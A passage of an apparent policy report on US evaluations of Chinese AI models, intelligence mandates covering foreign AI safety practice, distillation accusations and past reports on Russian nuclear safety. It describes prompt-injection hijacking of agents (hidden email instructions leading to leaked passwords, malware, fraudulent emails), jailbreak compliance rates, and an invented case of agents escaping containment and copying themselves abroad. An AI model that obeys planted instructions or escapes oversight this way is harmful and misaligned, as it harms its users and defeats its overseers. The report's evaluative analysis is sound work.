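| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
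| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Similar to GPT-5.2, then six months old |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | None in the text | Well behind the best US models on cyberattacks |

In 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

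Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but CAISI found its progress uneven. It scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and well below GPT-5's 73.5%. But it slightly outscored GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems. CAISI thought the release mattered mostly as a sign that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models close to the country's best.

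GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. It seems to be the newest public evaluation of a Chinese model. Their main test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

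UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

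The White House argues that American models preview what adversaries will soon have. GLM-5.2's results suggest that, in hacking, adversaries may be only about four months behind.

### How does CAISI measure the gap?

CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions.

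CAISI (2026) first ran V4 Pro on rented cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To rule out a faulty installation, it reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on a set of graduate-level science questions. It then tested the models on tasks in five areas (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), controlling how much text each model could process and which software tools it could use.

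CAISI next recorded which model had solved which task. It assumed that each model *i* has a single ability, θᵢ, and each task *j* a single difficulty, δⱼ, and that the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. That chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models even if some of them weren't tested on every task.

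The models' abilities are measured in points, and every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI converts points into months by plotting each model's ability against its release date and drawing a trend line through the best models from each country. The gap is the time between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model doing the same. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

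### How reliable is the estimate?

DeepSeek's own tests gave a much smaller gap. By its figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
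| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking exercises | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro comes close on the first three, which are well-known kinds of test. It falls far behind on PortBench, which is secret, so a developer cannot train a model on its tasks. This supports CAISI's lower estimate. But outsiders cannot check a secret test, and CAISI inferred V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the exercises. CAISI did choose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards against cherry-picking.

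The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also objected that CAISI's chart shows American models pulling further ahead, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. The article suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

CAISI's later work gives some support to the first part of this criticism. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched a model from the previous December, which puts it six months behind, compared with eight for V4 Pro. The two charts use slightly different sets of benchmarks, so the change may not be real, but there is little sign that the gap is widening. Six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the gap in general ability, though it remains uncertain whether that gap is growing or shrinking.

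Small choices in the set-up can also change the scores. When CAISI left out a custom prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. The model's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have revised it later or misprinted a date.

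American models sometimes had an unfair advantage, too. CAISI read the transcripts of its Cybench tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up an answer online, and none in which a DeepSeek model had. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so this could have raised GPT-5's score slightly, but not by enough to explain its lead of more than 30 percentage points over DeepSeek V3.1.

The way officials present the results gives more reason to suspect politics than the results themselves do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 evaluation by claiming that "American AI dominates", and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI". But CAISI has also published findings that do not suit this message. In 2025 it found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35%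 less on average. Seven months later it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would probably have left out the later result if it were shaping its measurements to please Lutnick.

### Hijacked agents

CAISI also tests how safely people can use Chinese models, particularly as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, without needing access to the user's computer. For example, when an office worker asks an agent to summarise her unread messages, it may obey a hidden instruction in one of them to send her passwords to a stranger.

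In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. According to NIST, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details in simulations.

By mid-2026 at least one Chinese developer had done much better. CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks in all three. It tried 31 published attacks on each model in a set of trial cases, then used whichever worked best to score the model on new cases. None of these attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones.

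Hijacking matters most to customers, who could lose money or data. It is also somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a hijacked agent acts against its user's wishes. But the agent is acting for another person, so the test does not show whether a model would pursue aims of its own.

### Jailbreaks and dangerous requests

The evidence on misuse is more relevant to catastrophic risk. In 2025, CAISI tested the models with openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST.

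GLM-5.2's results were more mixed. CAISI asked it 30 questions with a clearly stated criminal purpose, such as how to sabotage a system or evade its defences. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require a model to build a working attack but state no criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks either.

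GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a wrong recipe would count against the model as much as a working one. In its three evaluations of 2026, CAISI published no estimate of how much a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen. It may have one, since NIST (2026) lists tests of chemical and biological capabilities among CAISI's regular work, and a government has good reasons to withhold the results.

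The comparison with American models is also not quite even. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and the Opus models with the filters their developers apply for public users, but tested GLM-5.2 without any additional filters, as someone who had downloaded it would run it. This is the right comparison for judging what a terrorist could get from each model. It is less fair to Z.ai as a developer, because the company may filter requests on its own service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI warned that results from the Chinese companies' own services might differ. It also described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

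### Censorship and adoption

CAISI addressed the Action Plan's question about Chinese Communist Party talking points and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did.

When CAISI asked questions in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot may have trained the model to satisfy Chinese censors while leaving it more open for foreign customers. The difference could also come from training on Chinese text that censors had already filtered.

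CAISI measures adoption mostly by counting downloads. Downloads of DeepSeek models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month. Download counts help show how many people a flaw could affect, but they don't include people who use a model through a company's website, and one download can serve thousands of people.

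### The 2026 threat assessment

ODNI publishes an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment, which gives the whole IC's view of dangers to the United States. The National Intelligence Council wrote the March 2026 edition with the help of every IC agency, according to ODNI (2026). The assessment contains broad judgements about countries, unlike CAISI's work, which tests particular models.

AI was a major theme of the US intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the intelligence community called AI a "defining technology" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in it. The assessment also covered AI in combat and economic competition, but not disinformation. According to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), the intelligence community thinks China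 aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030.

An analyst could reach these judgements from Chinese government plans, spending and published research, without a source inside any laboratory. They cover China's aims and strength but not how carefully its laboratories test their models.

The assessment also came out almost three months before NSPM-11, so it cannot reflect any changes resulting from section 4(e). The next edition, which ODNI would normally publish in early 2027, will be the first since Trump made foreign AI a collection priority and the first under Clayton. A judgement in that edition on how Chinese laboratories handle dangerous models would be the clearest public sign yet that the IC is studying the question.

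### The accusations of distillation

The White House issued a memo on distillation in April 2026, and in September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published detailed accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered the campaigns.

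The agencies wrote that the companies hid their identities by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around American developers' bans on customers in China. The companies shared pools of premium accounts, and when one access route closed, their software automatically switched to another. They particularly wanted records of a model's reasoning, because another model can learn from the steps as well as from the final answer.

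The agencies advised American developers to look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. Developers could then give suspected copiers subtly altered answers or move them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without being told.

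Some of the accusations are specific. MiniMax, for example, allegedly used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own software work and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. This detail probably comes from an American developer's records of what customers typed, or from intercepted communications. But in the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies listed models, dates and skills without explaining how they knew, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

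NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following month. Neither can have helped to train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have carelessly combined evidence from different periods. The error, if it is one, doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it makes the list less useful for working out which American models DeepSeek copied from to train any particular model.

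The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak evidence, since the agencies counted billions of tokens and developers train large models on trillions. But a small amount of excellent data can matter a great deal late in training, so the claim could still be right. Testing it would require performance results from before and after the models were trained on the distilled data, and only the companies have those.

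The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omitted the true cost of data obtained by distillation. If the distillation accusation is true, the criticism is fair, but the agencies did not give a corrected figure.

The companies could partly dispute the word "malicious", though using false identities and evading bans is harder to defend. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, and most of the breaches they described were of American companies' terms of use. One of the models on Moonshot's list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight, so Moonshot could have downloaded it.

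*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) called the document an intelligence advisory. The document draws on intelligence, but it is mainly a warning to American companies about how to protect themselves, which makes it counterintelligence. It is still useful to analysts of foreign AI, because if Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, blocking their access could slow them down, and the eight-month gap would partly reflect how well American companies guard their models. The agencies' lists of what DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly tried to copy include reasoning, programming, legal work and customer service, but not safeguards.

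### What the published findings cover

Sorted by subject, the agencies' publications look like this:

| Subject | Published findings | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chinese models trail by about six to eight months in general and perhaps four in hacking | CAISI on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 |
| | Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than the best US models but stronger than GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI |
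| | China is the most capable competitor | ODNI's threat assessment |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models grew quickly, while Kimi K2 Thinking had few at first | CAISI on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 |
| Theft | Six companies distilled American models on a large scale | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Product security | DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to hijack and jailbreak; GLM-5.2 was more robust | CAISI on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 |
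| | Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building attacks | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Developer safety practice | Z.ai reported no results of its own on safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |

The last row contains little, and even that finding is ambiguous because Z.ai may have run the tests and kept the results private, as companies often do.

The jailbreak results don't belong in that row because they are only indirect evidence of how a developer handles catastrophic risk. If a Chinese model explains how to grow a pathogen after a well-known jailbreak, its developer may never have considered the danger, or may have tested the model carefully and concluded that it knew too little biology to help anyone. Another developer might rely on filters in its own service, or see little point in training refusals into a model when users can remove them. These companies would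 all get the same bad score, but they would probably behave very differently if their next model were dangerous.

A good score can also mislead. The security agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had trained on large amounts of output from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. American models refuse many dangerous requests, and a model trained on their answers may learn to refuse some of the same ones. GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks could therefore come partly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautions, in which case analysts who credited all of it to Z.ai would overestimate how much the company worries about misuse.

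Analysts would learn more from repeated tests. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were vulnerable to a common jailbreak, so the company had a chance to fix this in later models. A fix would show that someone at DeepSeek reads such reports and has the authority to act on them. It would not show the company's motive, since a company that cared only about losing business customers would make the same fix.

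## Do the mandates cover how foreign developers handle catastrophic risk?

The mandates only partly cover how foreign developers handle catastrophic risk. The instructions now in force clearly require agencies to learn what dangerous things a foreign model can do. They seldom require agencies to learn how its developer tests it, contains it or decides whether to release it, although their wording often allows analysts to investigate these questions if they choose.

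### Five invented cases

Imagine that a Chinese laboratory has trained a frontier model, and that US agencies have a chance to learn the following facts:

1. The model can break into a power company's network without human help.
2. During a test, agents built on the model escaped from their sealed environment and copied themselves to rented servers abroad. Engineers shut them down two days later, and the company told nobody.
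3. The laboratory found that the model could coach a novice through making a pathogen. It postponed the release for three months to fix this and lost customers to a competitor.
4. The laboratory keeps the model's weights on a server from which several hundred employees could copy them.
5. A ministry in Beijing is drafting an emergency plan for a model that nobody can shut down. The plan would settle who cuts the power to data centres and who calls foreign governments.

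Only the hacking ability is a matter of capability. The rest is conduct, by a company or a government.

In the table below, "clearly" means that an agency that ignored the fact would plainly fall short of the instruction. "Arguably" means that an analyst could cite the instruction to justify studying the fact, but an agency could ignore the fact and still claim to comply. "Not covered" means that an analyst would have to justify studying the fact on other grounds. Agencies almost certainly have such grounds, including older and broader priorities on China.

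| Fact | NSM-25 (rescinded) | Action Plan | NSPM-11, section 4(e) | Statutes in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hacking ability | Arguably | Clearly | Clearly | Clearly |
| Hidden escape | Not covered | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |
| Release delayed for safety | Not covered | Arguably | Not covered | Arguably |
| Poorly guarded weights | Not covered | Arguably | Clearly | Arguably |
| Emergency plan | Not covered | Not covered | Arguably | Not covered |

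The ratings for statutes are based mainly on section 1535, which set up the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. The DNI's strategy for intelligence on emerging technologies is a plan for dividing up work, so it adds little about any particular fact.

### Why some entries are doubtful

NSM-25 covers the least because Biden aimed its intelligence orders at foreign spying on American AI. The review of priorities might have covered the model's hacking ability, since a Chinese spy service could use the model to break into an American laboratory. The review would not have covered the other facts. Biden also made it US policy to support safer AI systems "worldwide", but he gave that goal to diplomats, not to the intelligence agencies.

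It is unclear how NSPM-11 applies to the hidden escape. Breaking out of a sealed environment takes skill, so an analyst could report it as evidence about a foreign technology. The company's silence could also count as governance that poses a threat, because the escaped agents might reach American computers from rented servers. But section 4(e) does not mention accidents, so an agency could describe the model's abilities in detail, never ask how the company handled the escape, and reasonably claim to have complied with the memorandum. Section 1535 covers the escape only through its requirement to assess work on AGI.

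The Action Plan's recommendation is easier to read as covering the delayed release than section 4(e) of Trump's order, even though agencies may ignore the recommendation and must follow the order. In the Plan, the phrase "that may have national security implications" describes the foreign project, so once a project qualifies, any important fact about it is relevant, including a decision to delay release. Section 4(e) requires the governance itself to "pose a threat", and a company that fixes a dangerous model before releasing it threatens nobody.

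This is the most disputable entry in the table. An analyst could follow the dangerous ability and the new release date as facts about a technology. Someone who hears only that a release has slipped also cannot yet know whether the reason is harmless. But the tests and the decision to wait are governance, and it would be odd to include them under "technologies" when Trump dealt with governance separately and set a condition for it. Section 1535 contains no such condition. According to AGORA's text, the steering committee must assess where adversaries' AI is heading "across various time horizons", and a laboratory that stops for safety problems will take longer to get there.

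Of the four kinds of conduct, poor protection of model weights has the strongest basis for collection, because section 4(e) covers the technology stack, including security measures. This model is good at hacking, so its theft by a terrorist group or another state would also threaten the United States. That basis therefore holds even if the threat condition applies to everything in the order. Section 1535 is a weaker basis. It would apply if an adversary such as North Korea stole and used the model.

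The ministry's emergency plan is not an AI "project", so the Action Plan does not cover it. It is a government policy, which section 4(e) does name, but whether it poses a threat depends on its contents. It might if it called for hiding accidents from other governments, but not if it called for alerting the US government. The entry is marked "arguably" because nobody can tell without reading the plan. If the plan turned out to be sensible, an analyst would have little reason under the order to follow it further.

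### The case for a broad reading

Supporters of a broad reading can argue that a foreign accident could harm Americans, since AI agents that escaped onto rented servers would not be confined to one country. Guest and O'Brien of IAPS described AI outside human control as a possible "shared competitor" of the United States and China. On this view, an agency that tracked Chinese chips and test scores but missed a Chinese accident would have missed a national security threat in the ordinary sense of the term.

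The White House acknowledged part of the problem when it wrote in the Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It was worried about American soldiers relying on such models, but Chinese engineers face the same difficulty. Officials who take this seriously have good reason to ask what happens when a Chinese model does something its makers did not expect.

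The Action Plan's wording is also broad enough to cover accidents. Guest wanted early warning of foreign AI development so that American leaders could "plan any responses that are needed". They would have less time to respond to an accident than to the release of a rival product, so warning of accidents would be at least as valuable.

NSPM-11 also supports this reading, because its list includes "AI governance and policies" as well as chips, models and military uses. That phrase must add something to the list, and it most obviously refers to the rules under which foreign governments and companies build AI. A rule that let developers hide dangerous failures would be a natural example of governance that poses a threat.

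There is also a practical argument, which is that evidence about capability and safety is often in the same document. For example, a developer has to test its model to know whether it can help make a pathogen. A collector who obtained the test report to learn what the model can do would also learn that the developer had checked for this danger, and might learn from the same document what the managers decided to do.

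This argument is strong for dangerous-capability tests and weaker for the rest. A report on a model's hacking skill would not normally describe who can copy its weights or what a ministry would do in an emergency, so a collector would usually have to look for that information specifically.

### The case for a narrow reading

Supporters of a narrow reading can point out that no public presidential text tells agencies to study the safety practices of foreign developers. The drafters could have named such practices, since Biden's NSM-25 ordered guidance for developers on measuring dangerous abilities, preventing misuse and testing whether safeguards work. Trump's NSPM-11 also addressed controllability, but required it only of American agencies' own systems.

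Two administrations with very different views on AI both described safe practice at home but left it out of their public orders on foreign intelligence. The omission could be accidental, but that is less likely when both administrations made it.

The stated purposes also support the narrow reading. Trump wanted "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries. Government Executive (2026) summarised NSPM-11 as an effort to speed up the use of AI and protect it from foreign theft and manipulation. Even IAPS, which worries about loss of control, put its praise for the Action Plan's intelligence recommendation under the heading "Monitoring Foreign Capabilities".

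Congress has followed a similar pattern. The table of contents published by U.S. Congress (2025) lists four sections in the AI subtitle of the intelligence act for 2026. Their headings concern security guidance, the IC's own use of AI, its policies for publicly available models, and DeepSeek. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 has a section headed "Countering hostile foreign cyber actors as a national intelligence priority", but no section heading in the bill names the safety of foreign AI as a priority.

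The officials who receive the intelligence also seem to have concerns other than catastrophic risk. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), quotes a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes this about American models is unlikely to ask how well a Chinese company has aligned its models. Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on the steering committee, but the areas he suggested concerned competition with China.

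Basumallik and colleagues describe adversaries as the committee's second main focus, after the Pentagon's own preparation for advanced AI. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. With so little time, it will probably start with the subjects that the law names.

The agencies' publications are consistent with this. According to Defense One (2026), the intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment treated Russia's use of AI on the battlefield as a greater concern than its deepfakes. Kozlowskyj read the 2026 edition as treating AI as "a structural force reshaping competition". CAISI's tests of Chinese models do cover safeguards, but only those in the finished product.

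*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a proposal in the House, suggests what a broader mandate might look like. It would set up a Pentagon team to continuously monitor China's progress towards AGI. The Pentagon would also define tiers of AGI to "inform intelligence collection requirements", emphasising abilities such as "model autonomy" and "strategic deception", which matter to people worried about loss of control.

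Harrigan would also have the Pentagon review the "preparedness frameworks, scaling policies, and risk management frameworks" of advanced AI developers. In these documents, companies explain which dangers they test for and what results would make them stop. The amendment does not specify whose frameworks the Pentagon should read. If it included Chinese ones, it would address foreign safety practice more directly than any public mandate now in force. But the team's yearly assessments of adversaries would cover military capabilities, such as autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, and the amendment is only a proposal. Its existence slightly favours the narrow reading, because a lawmaker who thought agencies already had to study autonomy and deception in foreign models would have less reason to write it.

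Chinese analysts have also read NSPM-11 as an order about threats. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes section 4(e) as an order to prioritise foreign technologies that "could present a threat" to the three American interests. That reading applies the threat condition to the whole list, though "could" softens the condition. The article predicts that Washington will use the findings for "risk labeling" and to mobilise allies. It does not suggest that American analysts will try to find out which Chinese laboratories are careful.

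Neither Fudan nor IAPS read the intelligence instructions as being about foreign safety practice. Their agreement is telling because a Chinese university has reasons to be suspicious of an American intelligence order, while American safety researchers have reasons to hope for a generous reading.

The narrow reading better describes what the public texts require, although they can fairly be read to allow the broader collection. The difference matters because agencies never have enough engineers, linguists or well-placed sources to collect everything they are allowed to. Under every mandate in the table, a manager could more easily justify choosing a source who knows a model's hacking scores than one who sits on a release committee. The narrow reading is therefore probably also the better forecast of what agencies do, unless they have different instructions in secret.

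### Would agencies notice a careful developer?

The threat condition in section 4(e) of the order directs attention to recklessness and away from care. If a laboratory hides an accident, an analyst can call its conduct a threat and report it, but the analyst has no threat to report if the same laboratory later holds back a dangerous model.

Suppose two Chinese laboratories each have four escapes over two years, and one of them also postpones three releases for safety reasons. A file that contains only threatening conduct would omit the postponements, so an American official choosing a partner for talks, or trying to predict which laboratory would stop if its next model were dangerous, would see no difference between them.

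The file could even lead an analyst to rank the laboratories in the wrong order. Copied records might show ten accidents at a careful laboratory that monitors its agents closely, and none at a careless one that failed to notice an agent's escape. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would have to know how each laboratory looks for accidents, which is part of its safety practice.

Errors of this kind would affect policy because American officials who heard only about Chinese failures would tend to assume that no Chinese developer would ever slow down, and that an American delay would only give away a lead. They might be right, but they would see much the same evidence if some Chinese developers were slowing down and nobody had reported it. One-sided reporting would also make Fudan's fear of "risk labeling" more reasonable, since allies would receive a list of Chinese dangers with no record of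 Chinese precautions.

The imbalance may be smaller than the wording suggests, partly because Section 4(e) also covers threats to American competitiveness. A Chinese company with a reputation for careful testing could win banks and hospitals away from American suppliers, which would make its safety practice a commercial threat. However, analysts who studied it for that reason would mainly want to know whether customers trusted the tests, not whether the tests were any good.

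Intelligence also arrives unsorted. An engineer recruited by the CIA would probably mention both the escape and the delay, and an intercepted meeting might cover both. The threat condition would then have less effect on what the agencies obtain than on what they write up and whom they recruit next. But an official who reads the finished report would not learn of a delay that appears only in raw notes.

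### Do the rules for analysts correct the imbalance?

A defender of the current mandates could reply that intelligence analysts are not allowed to ignore favourable evidence. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) requires them to consider contrary information and alternative explanations, explain how uncertain they are, and use all relevant information available. They should also identify important gaps and work with collectors to fill them.

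These rules would help in some cases. If an analyst called a laboratory reckless despite knowing it had held back a dangerous model for three months, a reviewer should send the draft back. The analyst would then have to revise the judgement or explain why the delay did not change it. The rules should also stop an analyst from assuming that a laboratory with no known accidents is safe.

But what the rules require depends on the question the analyst is answering. A delay for safety is contrary evidence if the question is whether a laboratory is reckless. An analyst assessing how well the laboratory's model can attack a power company can leave the delay out without breaking any rule, because it is irrelevant to that question. Section 4(e) gives analysts much more reason to ask about attacks than about recklessness.

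The rules also don't help when nobody has collected the evidence. An analyst who notices the gap can request more collection, but the request competes with others for the same sources. A request about missile guidance will usually be easier to justify than one about the minutes of a foreign developer's release committee. The analyst would have a much stronger case if the DNI had ranked foreign AI safety as a separate subject.

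The reply is therefore right about finished judgements on a developer's conduct but weak on everything that comes before them. Good analysts can keep one-sided evidence from leading to an overconfident conclusion, but they cannot balance a file when collectors were not instructed to look for half of what belongs in it.

### What secret texts could change

Some entries in the table would stay the same under almost any secret instruction. For example, agencies would have to study a foreign model that can break into power companies whatever the annex to NSPM-11 contains. The entries for the hidden escape and the ministry's draft emergency plan are much less certain. The escape would be clearly covered if the annex had one line about accidents at foreign laboratories, and the plan would be clearly covered if it had one line about Chinese crisis planning.

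NSPM-11 offers weak evidence that the annex may cover incidents. It defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term anywhere else in the public text. Drafters normally define terms they intend to use, so the term may appear in the annex, though it could also be left over from an earlier draft. Even if the annex does use it, the definition is better suited to repairing American systems than to studying Chinese ones.

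Biden disclosed only one subject from his own annex, countering adversaries' use of AI. This is weak evidence for the narrow reading, because the subject concerns hostile use rather than safety practice.

Congress's classified funding schedule for 2026 could also pay for a team to study Chinese AI safety, in which case the table's entries for statutes would be too low. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51*, any senator may review the classified annex that contains the schedule, subject to the Senate's rules, so senators can check whether it funds such a team.

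Secret instructions could also narrow the coverage. For example, the DNI could tell agencies to concentrate on chips and military systems and leave foreign governance to diplomats, and the public would see no change in section 4(e). The entries marked "arguably" are the most vulnerable, because they are covered only if an analyst chooses to read the wording broadly.

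## Has a rival's safety record been an intelligence requirement before, and should it be one for AI?

From October 1998 to January 2013, Congress required US intelligence agencies to report annually on the safety and security of Russia's nuclear facilities and nuclear forces. The reports suggest that agencies can assess how carefully another country handles a dangerous technology. But Russia let Americans into many of its nuclear sites, which helped the analysts, and nobody studying Chinese AI laboratories can expect similar access.

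### The reports on Russian nuclear safety

The statute, *Additional annual reports from the Director of National Intelligence* (2004) in the US Code, required the agencies to discuss Russia's ability to maintain its nuclear forces, the security of its civilian and military nuclear sites, the reliability of safety systems at the civilian sites, and the reliability of command and control over the weapons. Each report had to be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

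Congress did not limit the reports to conduct that threatened the United States, so analysts had as much reason to report that Russian controls worked as to report that they didn't. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11, by contrast, covers foreign AI governance only where that governance poses a threat.

The third report, the National Intelligence Council's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities and Military Forces* (2002), judged an accidental or unauthorised launch highly unlikely as long as existing safeguards stayed in place. The council was more worried about theft. Thieves had taken 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from one Russian organisation in 1992 and 3 kilograms in Moscow in 1994. The council thought other thefts had gone undetected, but it did not know how much material was missing. Soviet planners had designed the security system to keep outsiders away, but by 2002 the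 main danger came from employees.

The council found that Russia's older reactors would never meet Western safety standards. Their most important shortcoming was the lack of a Western-style containment structure to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Russian plants mostly used the stricter of two methods to prevent accidental chain reactions, but the council doubted that staff routinely followed their own rules. The United States had helped pay for a fence around a building that held weapons-usable material. The council repeated US auditors' finding that employees left the gate open and unguarded all day because the combination lock was too much trouble.

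Later reports recorded improvements as well as faults. According to ODNI's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities and Military Forces* (2011), the tenth in the series, Russia had run safety tests at all its nuclear power plants after the Fukushima accident and planned to spend about $530 million on upgrades. Analysts could not tell whether the Russian nuclear regulator had gained any real power when it became independent in 2010.

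Much of the evidence came from Russian officials and newspapers, and some of it was poor. In 2002 the council passed on a Russian general's claim that the authorities had twice stopped terrorists from scouting nuclear weapons stores. Nine years later ODNI added that the general's successor disputed the story and said the supposed terrorists had been picking mushrooms.

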